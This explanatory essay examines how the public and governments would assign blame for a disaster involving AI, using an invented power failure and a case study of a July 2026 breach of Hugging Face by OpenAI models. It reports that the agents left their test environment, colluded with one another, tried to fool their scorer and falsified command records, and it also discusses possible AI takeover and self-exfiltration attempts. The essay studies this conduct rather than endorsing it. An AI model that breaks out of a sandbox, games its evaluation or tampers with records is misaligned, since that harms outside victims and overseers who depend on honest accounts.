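# Would People Agree That an AI Caused a Disaster? Disputed Causes and Partisan Division

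## What it means to disagree about the cause of a disaster

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, and some of those computers run equipment that people depend on. If an AI system played a part in a disaster, some people might say that the system acted by itself, others that a criminal or a foreign government used it, and others that something simply broke. People have long disagreed about the causes of epidemics, oil spills and cyberattacks, often along party or national lines, and scholars in political science, psychology and law have developed terms to describe these disputes. The disputes matter because people who accept different explanations may ask their governments for different things.

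### Four accounts of one power failure

In an invented case, the power fails on a January night across a region of several million people and stays off for two days. Forty-three people die, most from cold or the fumes of indoor generators. Engineers find traces of an AI agent in the grid's control network. An AI agent is a program that plans and carries out many-step tasks without a person approving each step. This one had entered with a maintenance contractor's password and opened circuit breakers at a dozen substations. A protective relay that should have confined the outage to one city had the wrong setting, and the outage spread. No record of the agent's instructions survives.

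Most of this has already happened somewhere, without AI. In December 2015, hackers cut the power to about 230,000 customers in western Ukraine, in the first publicly acknowledged successful cyberattack on a power grid. A malfunction in protection systems blacked out most of Chile in February 2025. Two months later, Spain and Portugal lost power for about ten hours, and at least eight people may have died as a result. In *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, Sabin (2026) reported new research on that ability.

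Four accounts of the invented case could compete. On the rogue AI account, the AI system caused the harm by taking actions no human had ordered. For example, a security firm might have asked the agent to probe a copy of the network, and the agent got into the real one. On the misuse account, a person, perhaps an extortionist seeking a ransom, deliberately used the AI system to cause the harm. On the foreign attack account, another state ordered or sponsored the harm, with or without AI. On the accident account, nobody intended the harm, which came from a fault, a misconfiguration or carelessness. For example, the contractor might have connected a maintenance agent to the live grid instead of the simulator, and the agent ran a routine test on real breakers.

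More than one of these accounts can be true. Suppose a foreign intelligence service ordered the agent to black out one city for an hour, as a warning, and the agent went on to open breakers across the region. The foreign attack account is then true of the first city, and the rogue AI account is true of the rest of the outage, which no human ordered. The accident account is also partly true, because the badly set relay helped the outage spread. But it can't be true both that somebody deliberately caused a given part of the harm and that nobody intended that part. Much of the apparent conflict between accounts would therefore disappear if people said which part of the harm they meant.

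In ordinary talk, people usually pick out one of several contributing factors as "the" cause, a habit called cause selection. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy* repeats the stock example of a fire started by lightning. People name the lightning and leave out the oxygen, though the fire needed both. The article is about illness and lifestyle, but its point that responsibility is not zero-sum also applies to the power failure. If two assassins independently shoot a mayor, and either bullet would have killed her, each is fully responsible for her death. Yet people often treat blame as a fixed quantity, and once they have found one guilty party they tend to let the others off. Someone who blames the foreign intelligence service for the power failure may lose interest in the relay's role.

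### What happened, who did it and who should answer for it

People who argue about "the cause" of the power failure may be arguing about any of three questions. The first is what physically happened: which breakers opened, in what order, and why the outage spread. The second is who or what did it. The third is who should answer for it, by paying, resigning, going to prison or changing how they work.

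Answering one of these questions can leave the others unanswered. The physical cause of the Spanish and Portuguese blackout was overvoltage, meaning voltage above what the equipment could tolerate, but that finding does not by itself identify anyone who should have prevented it. In the invented case, two neighbours might accept the engineers' whole timeline, including the AI agent's commands. One wants to hold the power company accountable for letting a single contractor's password give access to a dozen substations, while the other wants to hold the agent's developer accountable for releasing a system that could do this. Conversely, a woman who suspects an extortionist and a man who suspects a foreign state may both want the power company's managers to resign. A pollster who asked all four "who was to blame?" would learn little about what any of them thought had happened.

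The law makes a similar distinction. On the conventional view that *Causation in the Law* describes, causation has two requirements in criminal law and the law of civil wrongs. Only the first, "cause in fact", is strictly about causes, and it usually depends on whether the harm would have occurred without the act. The second, which lawyers call "proximate cause", involves moral judgement, as courts decide whether the link between act and harm is of a kind that should make someone liable.

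Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to quantify the separation between cause, responsibility and blame. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) starts from the usual idea that a factor either is or is not a cause of an outcome, then adds degrees of responsibility and blame, which he developed with the computer scientist Hana Chockler. A factor's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that factor alone.

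In the invented case, the region goes dark only because the agent opened the breakers and the relay had the wrong setting. If either had been absent, most of the region would have kept its power. N is therefore 0 for both, and each has a responsibility of 1. The two figures can add up to 2 because the measure does not divide a fixed total among the causes. If a second intruder had sent the same commands at the same moment, the outage would have depended on the agent's commands only with the intruder's removed. N would then be 1, and the agent's responsibility would fall to 1/2.

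The degree of blame takes into account what a person knew. It is the degree of responsibility she could have expected to bear, averaged over the situations she thought possible when she acted. If the engineer who set the relay thought there was a 1 in 100 chance that her setting would let an outage spread, her degree of blame is about 1/100, although her degree of responsibility is 1. The degree of blame still leaves out much that people care about. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* lists intentions, foresight and the justification for acting as crucial to judgements of blame, and none of them enters the degree of responsibility.

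When two assassins shoot the same victim and either bullet would have killed him, Halpern's formula gives each a responsibility of 1/2, though morally each is wholly responsible. Neither answer is wrong, because they measure different things. Some disagreement would therefore remain after even the best inquiry, since two people who know all the same facts can still weigh foresight, intention and duty differently.

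### Stone's causal stories

The best-known scheme for sorting popular accounts of causes comes from the political scientist Deborah Stone's article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989). According to Adams's *Individual Interpretation Matters* (2012), Stone starts from the idea that people understand events within one of two frameworks. In the natural framework, things happen by fate or accident, and people can at most soften the effects. In the social framework, events result from somebody's will, and somebody could have controlled them. A causal story can move a harm, in Stone's words, "from the realm of fate to the realm of human agency".

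Stone then asks whether the action was purposeful or unguided and whether anyone intended its consequences. Combining the answers gives four kinds of cause. The table lists them and adds the accounts of the power failure that fit each one.

| | Consequences intended | Consequences not intended |
|---|---|---|
| **Purposeful action** | Intentional cause, such as oppression or a successful conspiracy. The misuse and foreign attack accounts belong here. | Inadvertent cause, such as carelessness or an unforeseen side effect. The accident account belongs here if someone was careless. |
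| **Unguided action** | Mechanical cause, such as a machine that does harm while working as designed. An AI agent that followed harmful orders exactly belongs here. | Accidental cause, such as the weather. The accident account belongs here if a part simply failed. |

The accident account covers two different kinds of cause. The deaths look like misfortune if a sound relay failed in extreme cold, but they look like the result of negligence if an engineer skipped a check, and then the families have someone to sue. A politician who calls the power failure "an accident" may be relying on listeners not to distinguish between the two.

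The rogue AI account has no clear place in the table. It only partly fits the definition of mechanical causes that the textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* takes from Stone's later work. These causes "have no will of their own", and humans have designed, programmed or trained them to produce certain consequences. If an AI agent blacks out a region against everyone's wishes, humans designed and trained it, but it did not produce the consequences they wanted. The AI is also not plainly a person, whose will could make the cause an intentional one in Stone's sense.

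How people classify a disaster caused by an AI will probably depend on whom they regard as the actor. People who think of the AI as a broken tool will call the deaths accidental, like deaths caused by the weather. People who focus on the company that built the AI will call the cause inadvertent, because the company released the product on purpose but did not intend the harm. People who think the AI has aims of its own will call the harm intentional. All three groups accept that the AI acted without orders, so even if the public agreed that a rogue AI caused the disaster, much of the argument about blame would remain.

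In both law and everyday life, people who trace a harm backwards tend to stop at a deliberate act. For example, they are more likely to stop at an arsonist's match than at a gust of wind. If people regard the AI's conduct as deliberate, they may stop at the machine and never reach the developer. If they regard it as one more mechanical link, they will keep looking until they reach the humans behind it. *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* describes a psychology experiment on a similar problem with two people. A tells B to attack someone, who dies, and the researchers varied which of the two had meant the victim to die. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) extends such questions to harms that involve AI.

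Researchers who catalogue AI risks have met the same difficulty and dealt with it by adding a category that Stone's scheme lacks, for an AI that does harm on purpose. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks gathered from published documents, records separately whether the documents present a human or an AI as the cause and whether they present the harm as intentional. Of the entries on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, 75 per cent are classed as human and intentional. Entries on loss of human agency and autonomy include every combination of human or AI cause and intended or unintended harm. The added category keeps the catalogue orderly, but it does not settle whom to hold responsible for a disaster.

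Stone argued more broadly that interested parties compete to place a harm in one category or another. Merry, in *Framing a Disaster in Multiple Media*, repeats Stone's example of drunk driving deaths, which people can blame on the drivers, poor vehicle design, unsafe roads, lax policing, or the bars that served the drinks. Merry's draft study followed American environmental groups after the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers and starting a three-month spill. The groups assigned blame before anyone knew the full details, using stories they already had about oil companies. Merry calls this "blame-casting". Groups with settled views about AI companies or a rival state could do the same the morning after the hypothetical power failure.

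Some evidence suggests that the choice of story changes minds. Adams gave 778 college students different versions of an argument about a disputed land use question in Montana. Some versions described the harm as deliberate and others as inadvertent, while a control group read a neutral text. The deliberate versions shifted opinion strongly, and the inadvertent ones moved students who had started on the other side. A local land dispute is very different from a disaster with 43 deaths, and Adams measured opinion immediately after the reading, before any effect had time to fade. Still, the result gives each side in a dispute over blame a reason to prefer a story in which someone caused the harm deliberately.

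Either party can adopt a causal story, and the story doesn't determine which policy follows. According to *Measles, Media and Memory*, a study of measles coverage in two American newspapers with different politics, Stone associated inadvertent causes with liberal explanations and intentional causes with conservative ones. Both newspapers used both kinds. Over the decades, their reporters first treated measles as an accident of nature, then blamed ignorance and budget cuts, and later blamed people who deliberately spread falsehoods about vaccines. Vaccination policy became more liberal over the same period, even though the stories became more conservative in Stone's terms.

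### Parties, countries and what people tell pollsters

Someone usually has to offer an answer to "who did it?" before the public can accept or reject it. An attribution is a public or official finding about who or what carried out an act. Even specialists can disagree about attributions. After hackers attacked Polish energy companies in December 2025, Poland's computer emergency team named the hacking group Berserk Bear, while the security companies ESET and Dragos named Sandworm. Western governments have tied both groups to Russia, so the dispute did not undermine the view that the attack came from abroad.

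Suppose that in the invented case the government blames the power failure on a foreign state, and a poll finds that 70 per cent of the governing party's supporters believe it, against 40 per cent of the opposition's. This 30-percentage-point difference is the partisan gap, and it could have several causes. Some respondents may be using motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether they welcome its conclusion. For example, an opposition voter who dislikes the government's foreign policy might demand stronger proof that a foreign state was responsible than that a minister was negligent. Others may give the answer that supports their party without fully believing it. Researchers call this expressive responding, or partisan cheerleading, and where it is common, polls overstate how much the two sides' beliefs differ. People may also have followed an elite cue, a signal from a party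 leader or other trusted figure about what to believe. This need not be foolish, since few voters can read a substation's logs, but groups that trust different leaders will reach different conclusions.

Supporters of rival parties in the same country can read the same inquiry report and vote for the same legislature, but when one country accuses another, the accused state's citizens may never see the evidence, because the accusing government wants to protect its intelligence sources. They hear about the accusation from officials who have strong reasons to deny it. The victims' government isn't neutral either. When a cyberattack disrupted fuel sales at Iranian petrol stations in October 2021, the head of Iran's civil defence accused the United States and Israel in an interview on state television.

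One kind of disagreement can also grow while the other shrinks. Attributing the power failure to a foreign attack might unite the parties at home while setting two countries against each other. Attributing it to a rogue AI might suit both governments, since it would mean neither had ordered the harm, but still divide the parties at home over whether to punish the company that built the AI.

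## The argument over whether an AI disaster would be recognised as one

Some people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone hope that a smaller disaster, which they call a warning shot, will come first and persuade governments to act. For this to work, a limited disaster must happen in time, people must see AI as its cause, they must respond by wanting less AI development, and someone must have a workable policy ready. If each of these four conditions had a 70 per cent chance of being met once the earlier ones were met, the chance of meeting all four would be about 24 per cent.

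Writers on AI risk disagree about how much a warning shot must achieve. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* defines a convincing one as an event after which more than half of policymakers want to stop AI development. Few disasters have persuaded that many policymakers. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, titotal (2024) expects much less harm to be enough. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and the Chernobyl accident slowed the growth of nuclear power despite a fairly low death toll.

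### What an event would have to do

Campaigners for a halt to advanced AI development have broken the problem into eight conditions. The table applies them to the invented power failure.

| Condition | What it requires | The power failure |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening. | Probably met, since hackers have cut power before, without AI. |
| Timely | It comes while people can still prevent something worse. | Unknown. |
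| Visceral | It makes a strong impression. | Met, at least in that country. |
| Sudden | The harm arrives within a short time. | Met. |
| Unexpected | It goes beyond what people had thought plausible. | Doubtful, since experts have warned of such attacks for years. |
| Perceived cause | People believe that AI caused it. | Doubtful, since four accounts compete. |
| Backlash | People turn against further AI development. | Doubtful, since they may blame a criminal or a rival state. |
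| Available response | A credible policy already has advocates. | Depends on work done beforehand. |

The condition about cause concerns what people believe. A blackout caused by a faulty relay could still produce hostility to AI development if the public wrongly blamed an AI, while one caused by an AI would not if everyone blamed the relay. Campaigners against AI therefore have a motive to blame it and AI companies have a motive to blame something else, so the public has reason to discount both groups' claims.

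Unexpected events tend to be hard to recognise. People who have never heard that an AI could act without orders may not consider that explanation when one does, while people who have long predicted it learn little from the event. The people most open to persuasion are probably those who understood the idea but thought it far-fetched.

Even people who blame AI may respond by wanting more of it. In 2025, after Chinese state hackers used Anthropic's model Claude to automate most of a hacking campaign, Anthropic argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. A hospital that has lost its records to an AI-assisted attack may well agree. If a rival state ordered such an attack during a wider crisis, the public would probably be angry at that state, and few people would think much about how companies develop AI.

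### The case for expecting confusion

The pessimists argue that people will blame a more familiar cause unless they already have AI in mind as a possible explanation before the disaster. Suppose an AI that runs life-support machines in many hospitals decides that costs and suffering would be lowest if the patients died. One hospital reports a power cut, another reports a bad software update, and a victim's family suspects murder. By the time investigators connect the deaths, much of the public has settled on an explanation or lost interest. This is a thought experiment, but it fits the early "blame-casting" that Merry observed after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

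People who already have a theory of AI may see an incident as confirming it. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, found that enthusiasts took the breach as proof of how good AI had become, campaigners against extinction risk took it as proof of how dangerous AI was, and security specialists took it as proof of OpenAI's carelessness.

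Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give another reason to expect that people would draw the wrong lesson from an AI disaster. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would not attack so clumsily that people could survive. A survivable disaster would therefore involve a weaker system, and AI companies could explain it without giving up their plans. If a terrorist used an AI to make a bioweapon, the companies might say that the danger was the wrong people having AI, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for pandemic defence. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, they might say that a smarter AI would have noticed the trick.

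Yudkowsky and Soares also point to warnings that have already failed. Around 2010, some people expected the world to take notice if an AI ever lied to its creators or tried to escape. AI systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and the public has mostly ignored it. Those tests were artificial and hurt nobody, so the response to a real, harmful attack is better evidence. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. According to Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026), the theft drew little reaction from policymakers.

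Digital Spirits suggests that the July 2026 breach may have got more attention partly because the AI companies stressed its importance. But Anthropic had also publicised the 2025 hacking campaign, which made front pages and was largely forgotten within weeks. Hearing a warning from an authoritative source may help, but it evidently isn't enough to make people remember it.

### The case for expecting leaders to act

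Optimists reply that ordinary disasters are a poor guide. Most politicians could wait for an oil spill or a plane crash before regulating because their own lives were not at stake. Optimists argue that a single AI disaster could kill everyone, including heads of government. Leaders who came to believe that would treat AI as they treat a possible war and would not need thousands of deaths to convince them.

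Nuclear weapons are the optimists' main precedent. Governments understood how destructive an atomic bomb could be before anyone had detonated one, and after the Second World War both the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament. But the American government's first response to the danger was to build a bomb. The two powers never agreed on terms for disarming, and each built thousands of warheads. The precedent supports the claim that frightened leaders act quickly, but gives much less reason to expect restraint.

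Events in 2026 offer some support for the optimists. By September, when an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described alarm in both parties in Washington, though no mass-casualty disaster had occurred. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had by then signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development (excerpted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*). But these people follow AI closely, so their alarm is weak evidence of how most voters would interpret a disaster.

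### Sputnik, where nobody disputed the cause

Writers who hope for a warning shot often cite Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. The comparison is useful because the Soviet Union announced the launch to the world, so nobody had to work out who was responsible.

Americans still disagreed about what the launch meant, partly along party lines. Time's *Defense* reported that the Democratic senator Henry Jackson called it "a week of shame and danger", while Charles Wilson, who had just retired as the Republican administration's defence secretary, called the launch "a nice technical trick". President Eisenhower told reporters that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air". A history published by NASA recounts that Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, began planning a public inquiry on the night of the launch. He saw an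 issue that mattered to the country and could also advance his career and his party.

The public seems to have been calmer than its leaders. *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) collects polls from the period. In one poll, 13 per cent thought the United States was dangerously behind, 36 per cent thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent thought it was at least level. Only half of a sample in Washington and Chicago saw the satellite as a blow to American prestige. The social psychologist Donald Michael told the seminar that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where leaders mistook the volume of news coverage for public concern.

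Within two weeks of the launch, however, the United States Information Agency reported near-hysteria in the country, in an analysis that NASA reproduces. The agency called its analysis informal and may have made the mistake that Michael described, so the polls are probably the better guide to what ordinary Americans thought.

Congress still passed the National Defense Education Act within a year of Sputnik's launch, putting large sums into schools and universities, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Officials did not need the public to share their alarm, nor did they need to agree with one another about what the satellite meant. This favours the optimists, but the new policy was to speed up. Spending on science also met less resistance than closing a profitable industry would. If Americans blamed a disaster on a Chinese AI system, the Sputnik precedent would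 suggest a faster race to build more powerful systems.

### A failed takeover attempt

An AI takeover attempt is an AI system's effort to gain power that humans could not take back. A failed attempt would be the most direct evidence for the rogue AI account. Early writers on AI risk doubted that anyone would see a failed attempt, because they expected a capable AI to wait until it was sure to win.

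titotal disputes this with a simple simulation. A thousand hostile AIs each estimate how many years of preparation they need for an 80 per cent chance of defeating humanity. The right answer is 10 years. Their estimates average 10, with a standard deviation of 2, so about two-thirds fall between 8 and 12. But the AI with the lowest estimate attacks first, and in repeated runs the first attack most often comes after about 3.8 years, far too early to succeed. With ten AIs the figure rises to about 7.5 years, and with three the first attacker sometimes waits long enough.

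The result depends on the AIs making independent mistakes. If most of them were copies of a few models, or had learned from similar data, their estimates would cluster and the first attack would come later. *Preparing for a Warning Shot* notes that companies often retrain and replace their models. A model that expected to lose its current goals in the next round of training might still make a clumsy early attempt.

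If engineers stopped the attempt early, they would probably have good records but little harm to show. Suppose an AI copies part of itself to an outside server before an engineer cuts the connection. The log would show the copying but not the reason for it. The company could say that the AI had misread an instruction to back up its files, or had imitated a science fiction story from its training data. Calling the incident a malfunction would suit the company, but it would also be a reasonable guess. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that people would be convinced if an AI were clearly caught defeating security measures to copy itself out, but concedes that more innocent-looking attempts would not convince them.

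A more destructive attempt would be harder to dismiss as a minor bug, but it could also destroy the evidence. The AI might erase its logs, or a fire might ruin the computers holding them. A virus designed with an AI's help might carry no sign of its origin, and the relevant conversations might be spread over several accounts or already deleted. People would then agree that something terrible had happened but be less likely to learn what caused it. The clearest warning would come from an attempt that did visible harm and left records outsiders could examine, but few attempts would do both.

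A failed attempt could also falsely reassure people. They might take its clumsiness as proof that AI is no threat, or credit a safety measure that had not helped stop it. A cunning enough AI could even fail on purpose to encourage that belief. In titotal's imagined history, people dismiss the first escapes as malware and ban AI development only after several later attacks have killed thousands. Repeated failures might therefore persuade people that AI is dangerous even if a single failure would not, provided that none of the early attempts succeeded.

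### Acting without agreement

A third position is that governments can act while people still disagree about the cause. After Chernobyl, official investigators first put most of the blame on the operators and later shifted much of it to the reactor's design. By then, many people in other countries had already turned against nuclear power.

Klonick applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that people can support mandatory incident reporting, independent audits and liability for harm to outsiders without believing that AI models are about to go rogue. But Klonick also takes a side on the cause, rejecting emergency shutdown powers as a remedy for the wrong problem because the evidence, in Klonick's view, points to companies that cut corners. A halt to AI development is even harder to separate from the rogue AI account, since few people would stop a whole industry over one company's misconfigured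 server.

Acting without an agreed cause can also go badly wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States responded to the September 11 attacks partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. They cite this as a sign that a minor AI disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if officials were ready to use it that way. By the same reasoning, officials who wanted a confrontation with China could use the disaster to start one. When a foreign link seems plausible, *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier AI Incident* recommends contacting the other country through a pre-agreed technical channel before blaming anyone in public.

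The pessimists are right if people's earlier views of AI largely determine which account of a disaster they accept, and if neither good evidence nor a trusted leader can change their minds afterwards. The optimists are right only if officials will restrain AI despite wanting it, even while voters disagree about the danger. The third position is strongest if people make similar demands whichever account they believe. A government can order audits without settling the cause if both sides want them, but it has to decide which account to believe if one side wants to shut down an AI company and the other wants to retaliate against a foreign state. How well it can decide will depend on whether the AI's records survive and whether anyone besides its developer can read them.

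## The OpenAI and Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face is a New York company that stores AI models and datasets for other developers to use. In July 2026, an intruder spent a weekend moving through its internal systems. The company soon worked out that the intruder was an AI, but it did not know whose until OpenAI told it. Nobody was hurt, so the case is less useful for predicting how a frightened public would behave than for studying how an explanation forms, and how often it changes, when an AI has done the damage.

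### An intruder without an owner

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had run the intrusion from beginning to end. The company had used its own AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and had reported the break-in to the police. It did not know which model the attacker had used, but supposed it was either a jailbroken commercial model (one made to ignore its safety rules) or an unrestricted open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run).

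Both guesses assumed that people had misused an AI. That was sensible at the time, because Chinese state hackers had misused Claude in 2025, while Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* described the July breach as the first publicly known case of an AI agent system designing and carrying out such an attack by itself.

The log was good evidence that an AI had acted. It recorded thousands of actions across many short-lived computing environments, and the operation appeared to run on software made for security research. But an AI agent can send the same commands whether a criminal ordered the break-in, an intelligence service did, or nobody did. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, told the Wall Street Journal that the intruder had looked through cybersecurity datasets rather than searching for anything a human thief could sell. That choice of target was only a weak clue, because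 a spy might also have wanted those datasets.

Hugging Face later had better evidence, because it recovered some of the agent's own logs from an outside computer that the agent was using as a base. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of the company's 27 July timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agent had opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with tests of hacking ability. Hugging Face inferred from this that the agent had been trying to cheat in a test, but OpenAI had already admitted by then that it was running one.

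### OpenAI finds its own models

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) admitted that the intruders were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, released that month, and a more capable unreleased one. During a test of their hacking ability, the models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The test, ExploitGym, consists of nearly 900 exercises in turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work to measure the most the models could do.

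OpenAI had learned of its own role only the day before, and partly by luck. According to its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this enquiry to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate odd activity in their own network. They found Hugging Face passwords or keys among the files the agents had left behind, and on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them while dealing with the break-in, and that the name of an OpenAI computer had turned up in its own investigation.

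Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* repeated the Wall Street Journal's report of a long delay. The ten days run from 11 July, when the agents got into Hugging Face's main systems. OpenAI says it told Hugging Face the day it found the connection and told the public a day later. By that account, OpenAI spent most of the ten days unaware of what its models had done, rather than keeping it secret.

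Other reports give different timings. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relayed a Reuters report that the companies first communicated on 20 July, which omits the customer enquiry. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI did not know until a week after the event, which fits if the week began when the intrusion ended on 13 July.

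How much blame OpenAI deserves depends partly on whether it hid its part in the break-in or failed to notice it. Most of the evidence about what OpenAI knew comes from OpenAI itself, but its behaviour supports its account. It asked the victim to cancel the passwords that tied OpenAI to the break-in, which a company trying to conceal its part would be unlikely to do.

Other details changed over the following weeks. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, followed the first corrections. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, independent groups that study the risks of AI, gave a fuller account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They read the agents' messages and records at OpenAI's offices. In September, OpenAI changed its description of the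 whole event in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*.

| Subject | First public version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| The unreleased model | A "pre-release" model | A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |
| Outside services affected | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, plus four accounts on four other services |
| Modal, a cloud computing company | The agent had got into Modal's systems | The agent had used an unsecured program that one of Modal's customers ran there, as Forlini reported |
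| Number of agents | "A combination" of models | About 1,200 agents exchanging messages, of which about 700 joined the attack, according to Wijk and colleagues |
| Purpose | To steal the answers to the test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Kind of event | Primarily a security problem | Misaligned behaviour, meaning that the models used methods their developer did not want |

The correction about the agents' purpose depended on the models' written reasoning, which OpenAI held and Hugging Face could not have had. An agent looking for the answers may open the same files as one trying to learn how the scoring works. Many of the agents had already found a way to produce correct answers, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their records and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it.

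Even OpenAI's records were not entirely reliable. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied, an agent had falsified the record of what a command did. The falsifications they found were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Investigators of this breach had more than a thousand transcripts and the agents' instructions, which are missing in the invented power failure, but they still had to ask whether the agents had tampered with the evidence.

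### If OpenAI had said nothing

For five days, the only public explanation was Hugging Face's guess about an unknown attacker, and that period could easily have been longer. The alert of 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own network, activity that OpenAI says played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked that network, OpenAI's staff might never have searched the files that contained the stolen passwords, in which case the company would have stayed silent out of ignorance.

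Hugging Face had its own lead, the name of the OpenAI computer, and it or the police would probably have asked OpenAI about it. But hackers often send attacks through machines they have already broken into, so OpenAI could have sincerely replied that it was another victim of the same attacker. Investigators would then have looked for a person who had broken into both companies, though no such person existed.

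Most people who followed the story would probably have accepted the misuse account. One reader who commented under Hugging Face's disclosure wondered how "they" were doing this with open-weight models, as though the company had established that such models were used. One comment proves little about the public, but it shows how quickly other people can start treating a victim's guess as fact.

Others might have blamed China. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, and Hugging Face had used one, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack after American models refused. That same month, according to Platformer, the American government said it would consider sanctions over claims that Chinese developers had copied American models. Schneier asked readers to imagine that the intruder had been a Chinese company's model, and predicted "an international crisis". Hugging Face's log, which did not name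 the model's owner, might have looked much the same in that case.

The truth might have come out even if OpenAI had not confessed. Journalists quickly found people at the company who were willing to talk about earlier trouble with its models, and one of them might have linked the breach to OpenAI. Investigators would have had fewer chances with a criminal gang or an intelligence service. OpenAI is a large company that reporters can contact, with hundreds of potential witnesses and a reason to keep Hugging Face's goodwill. The attribution in July 2026 was fast and nearly undisputed because the AI's owner confessed, and investigators of a future disaster can't count on a confession.

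### What kind of failure was it?

After the confession, few people disputed that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, but people disagreed about what sort of event it was and who should be held responsible.

Those who saw a loss of control pointed out that nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) that the agent "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". In the same article, Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, replied that humans had decided to switch off the safeguards and that the system had followed its instructions.

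The August findings favour Shea-Blymyer's view of the instructions. The instructions required each agent to use one specified flaw in a practice target, and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. OpenAI had also intended the agents to work in isolation from one another. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task but joined it anyway, partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

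But the agents were not trying to seize power from humans. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a shorter summary of the findings, that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Most of their deceptions were aimed at the scoring program. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, noticed that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, it ran the command as a simulation. The breach therefore fits the rogue AI account but does not resemble the takeover attempts that worry writers on extinction.

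Many security specialists thought that talk of rogue models took too much blame away from OpenAI. In Combs (2026), *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, Timnit Gebru, who directs the Distributed AI Research Institute, complained that the press was discussing models instead of "what OpenAI just did". Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning group, compared OpenAI to a chemical company whose product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. Chaudhry said people would demand stronger safeguards from such a company rather than admire the chemical.

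OpenAI's own report provides the best evidence of negligence. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity in the research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal service crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken control of it. They shut the service down and made repairs, but the tests resumed on 7 July and agents were on the open internet the next day. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) concluded that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

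OpenAI answers that it has to remove safeguards to find out what a model can do, and that the agents exploited previously unknown flaws. It also concedes that, with hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals. This defence explains why the models were able and willing to hack, but not why they could attack another company for three days before anyone at OpenAI noticed. On this evidence, the charge of carelessness seems sound. Carelessness is also compatible with a loss of control, as Platformer argued, because a company can be responsible for models it doesn't fully control. The rogue AI account and the accident account are therefore both true of this breach.

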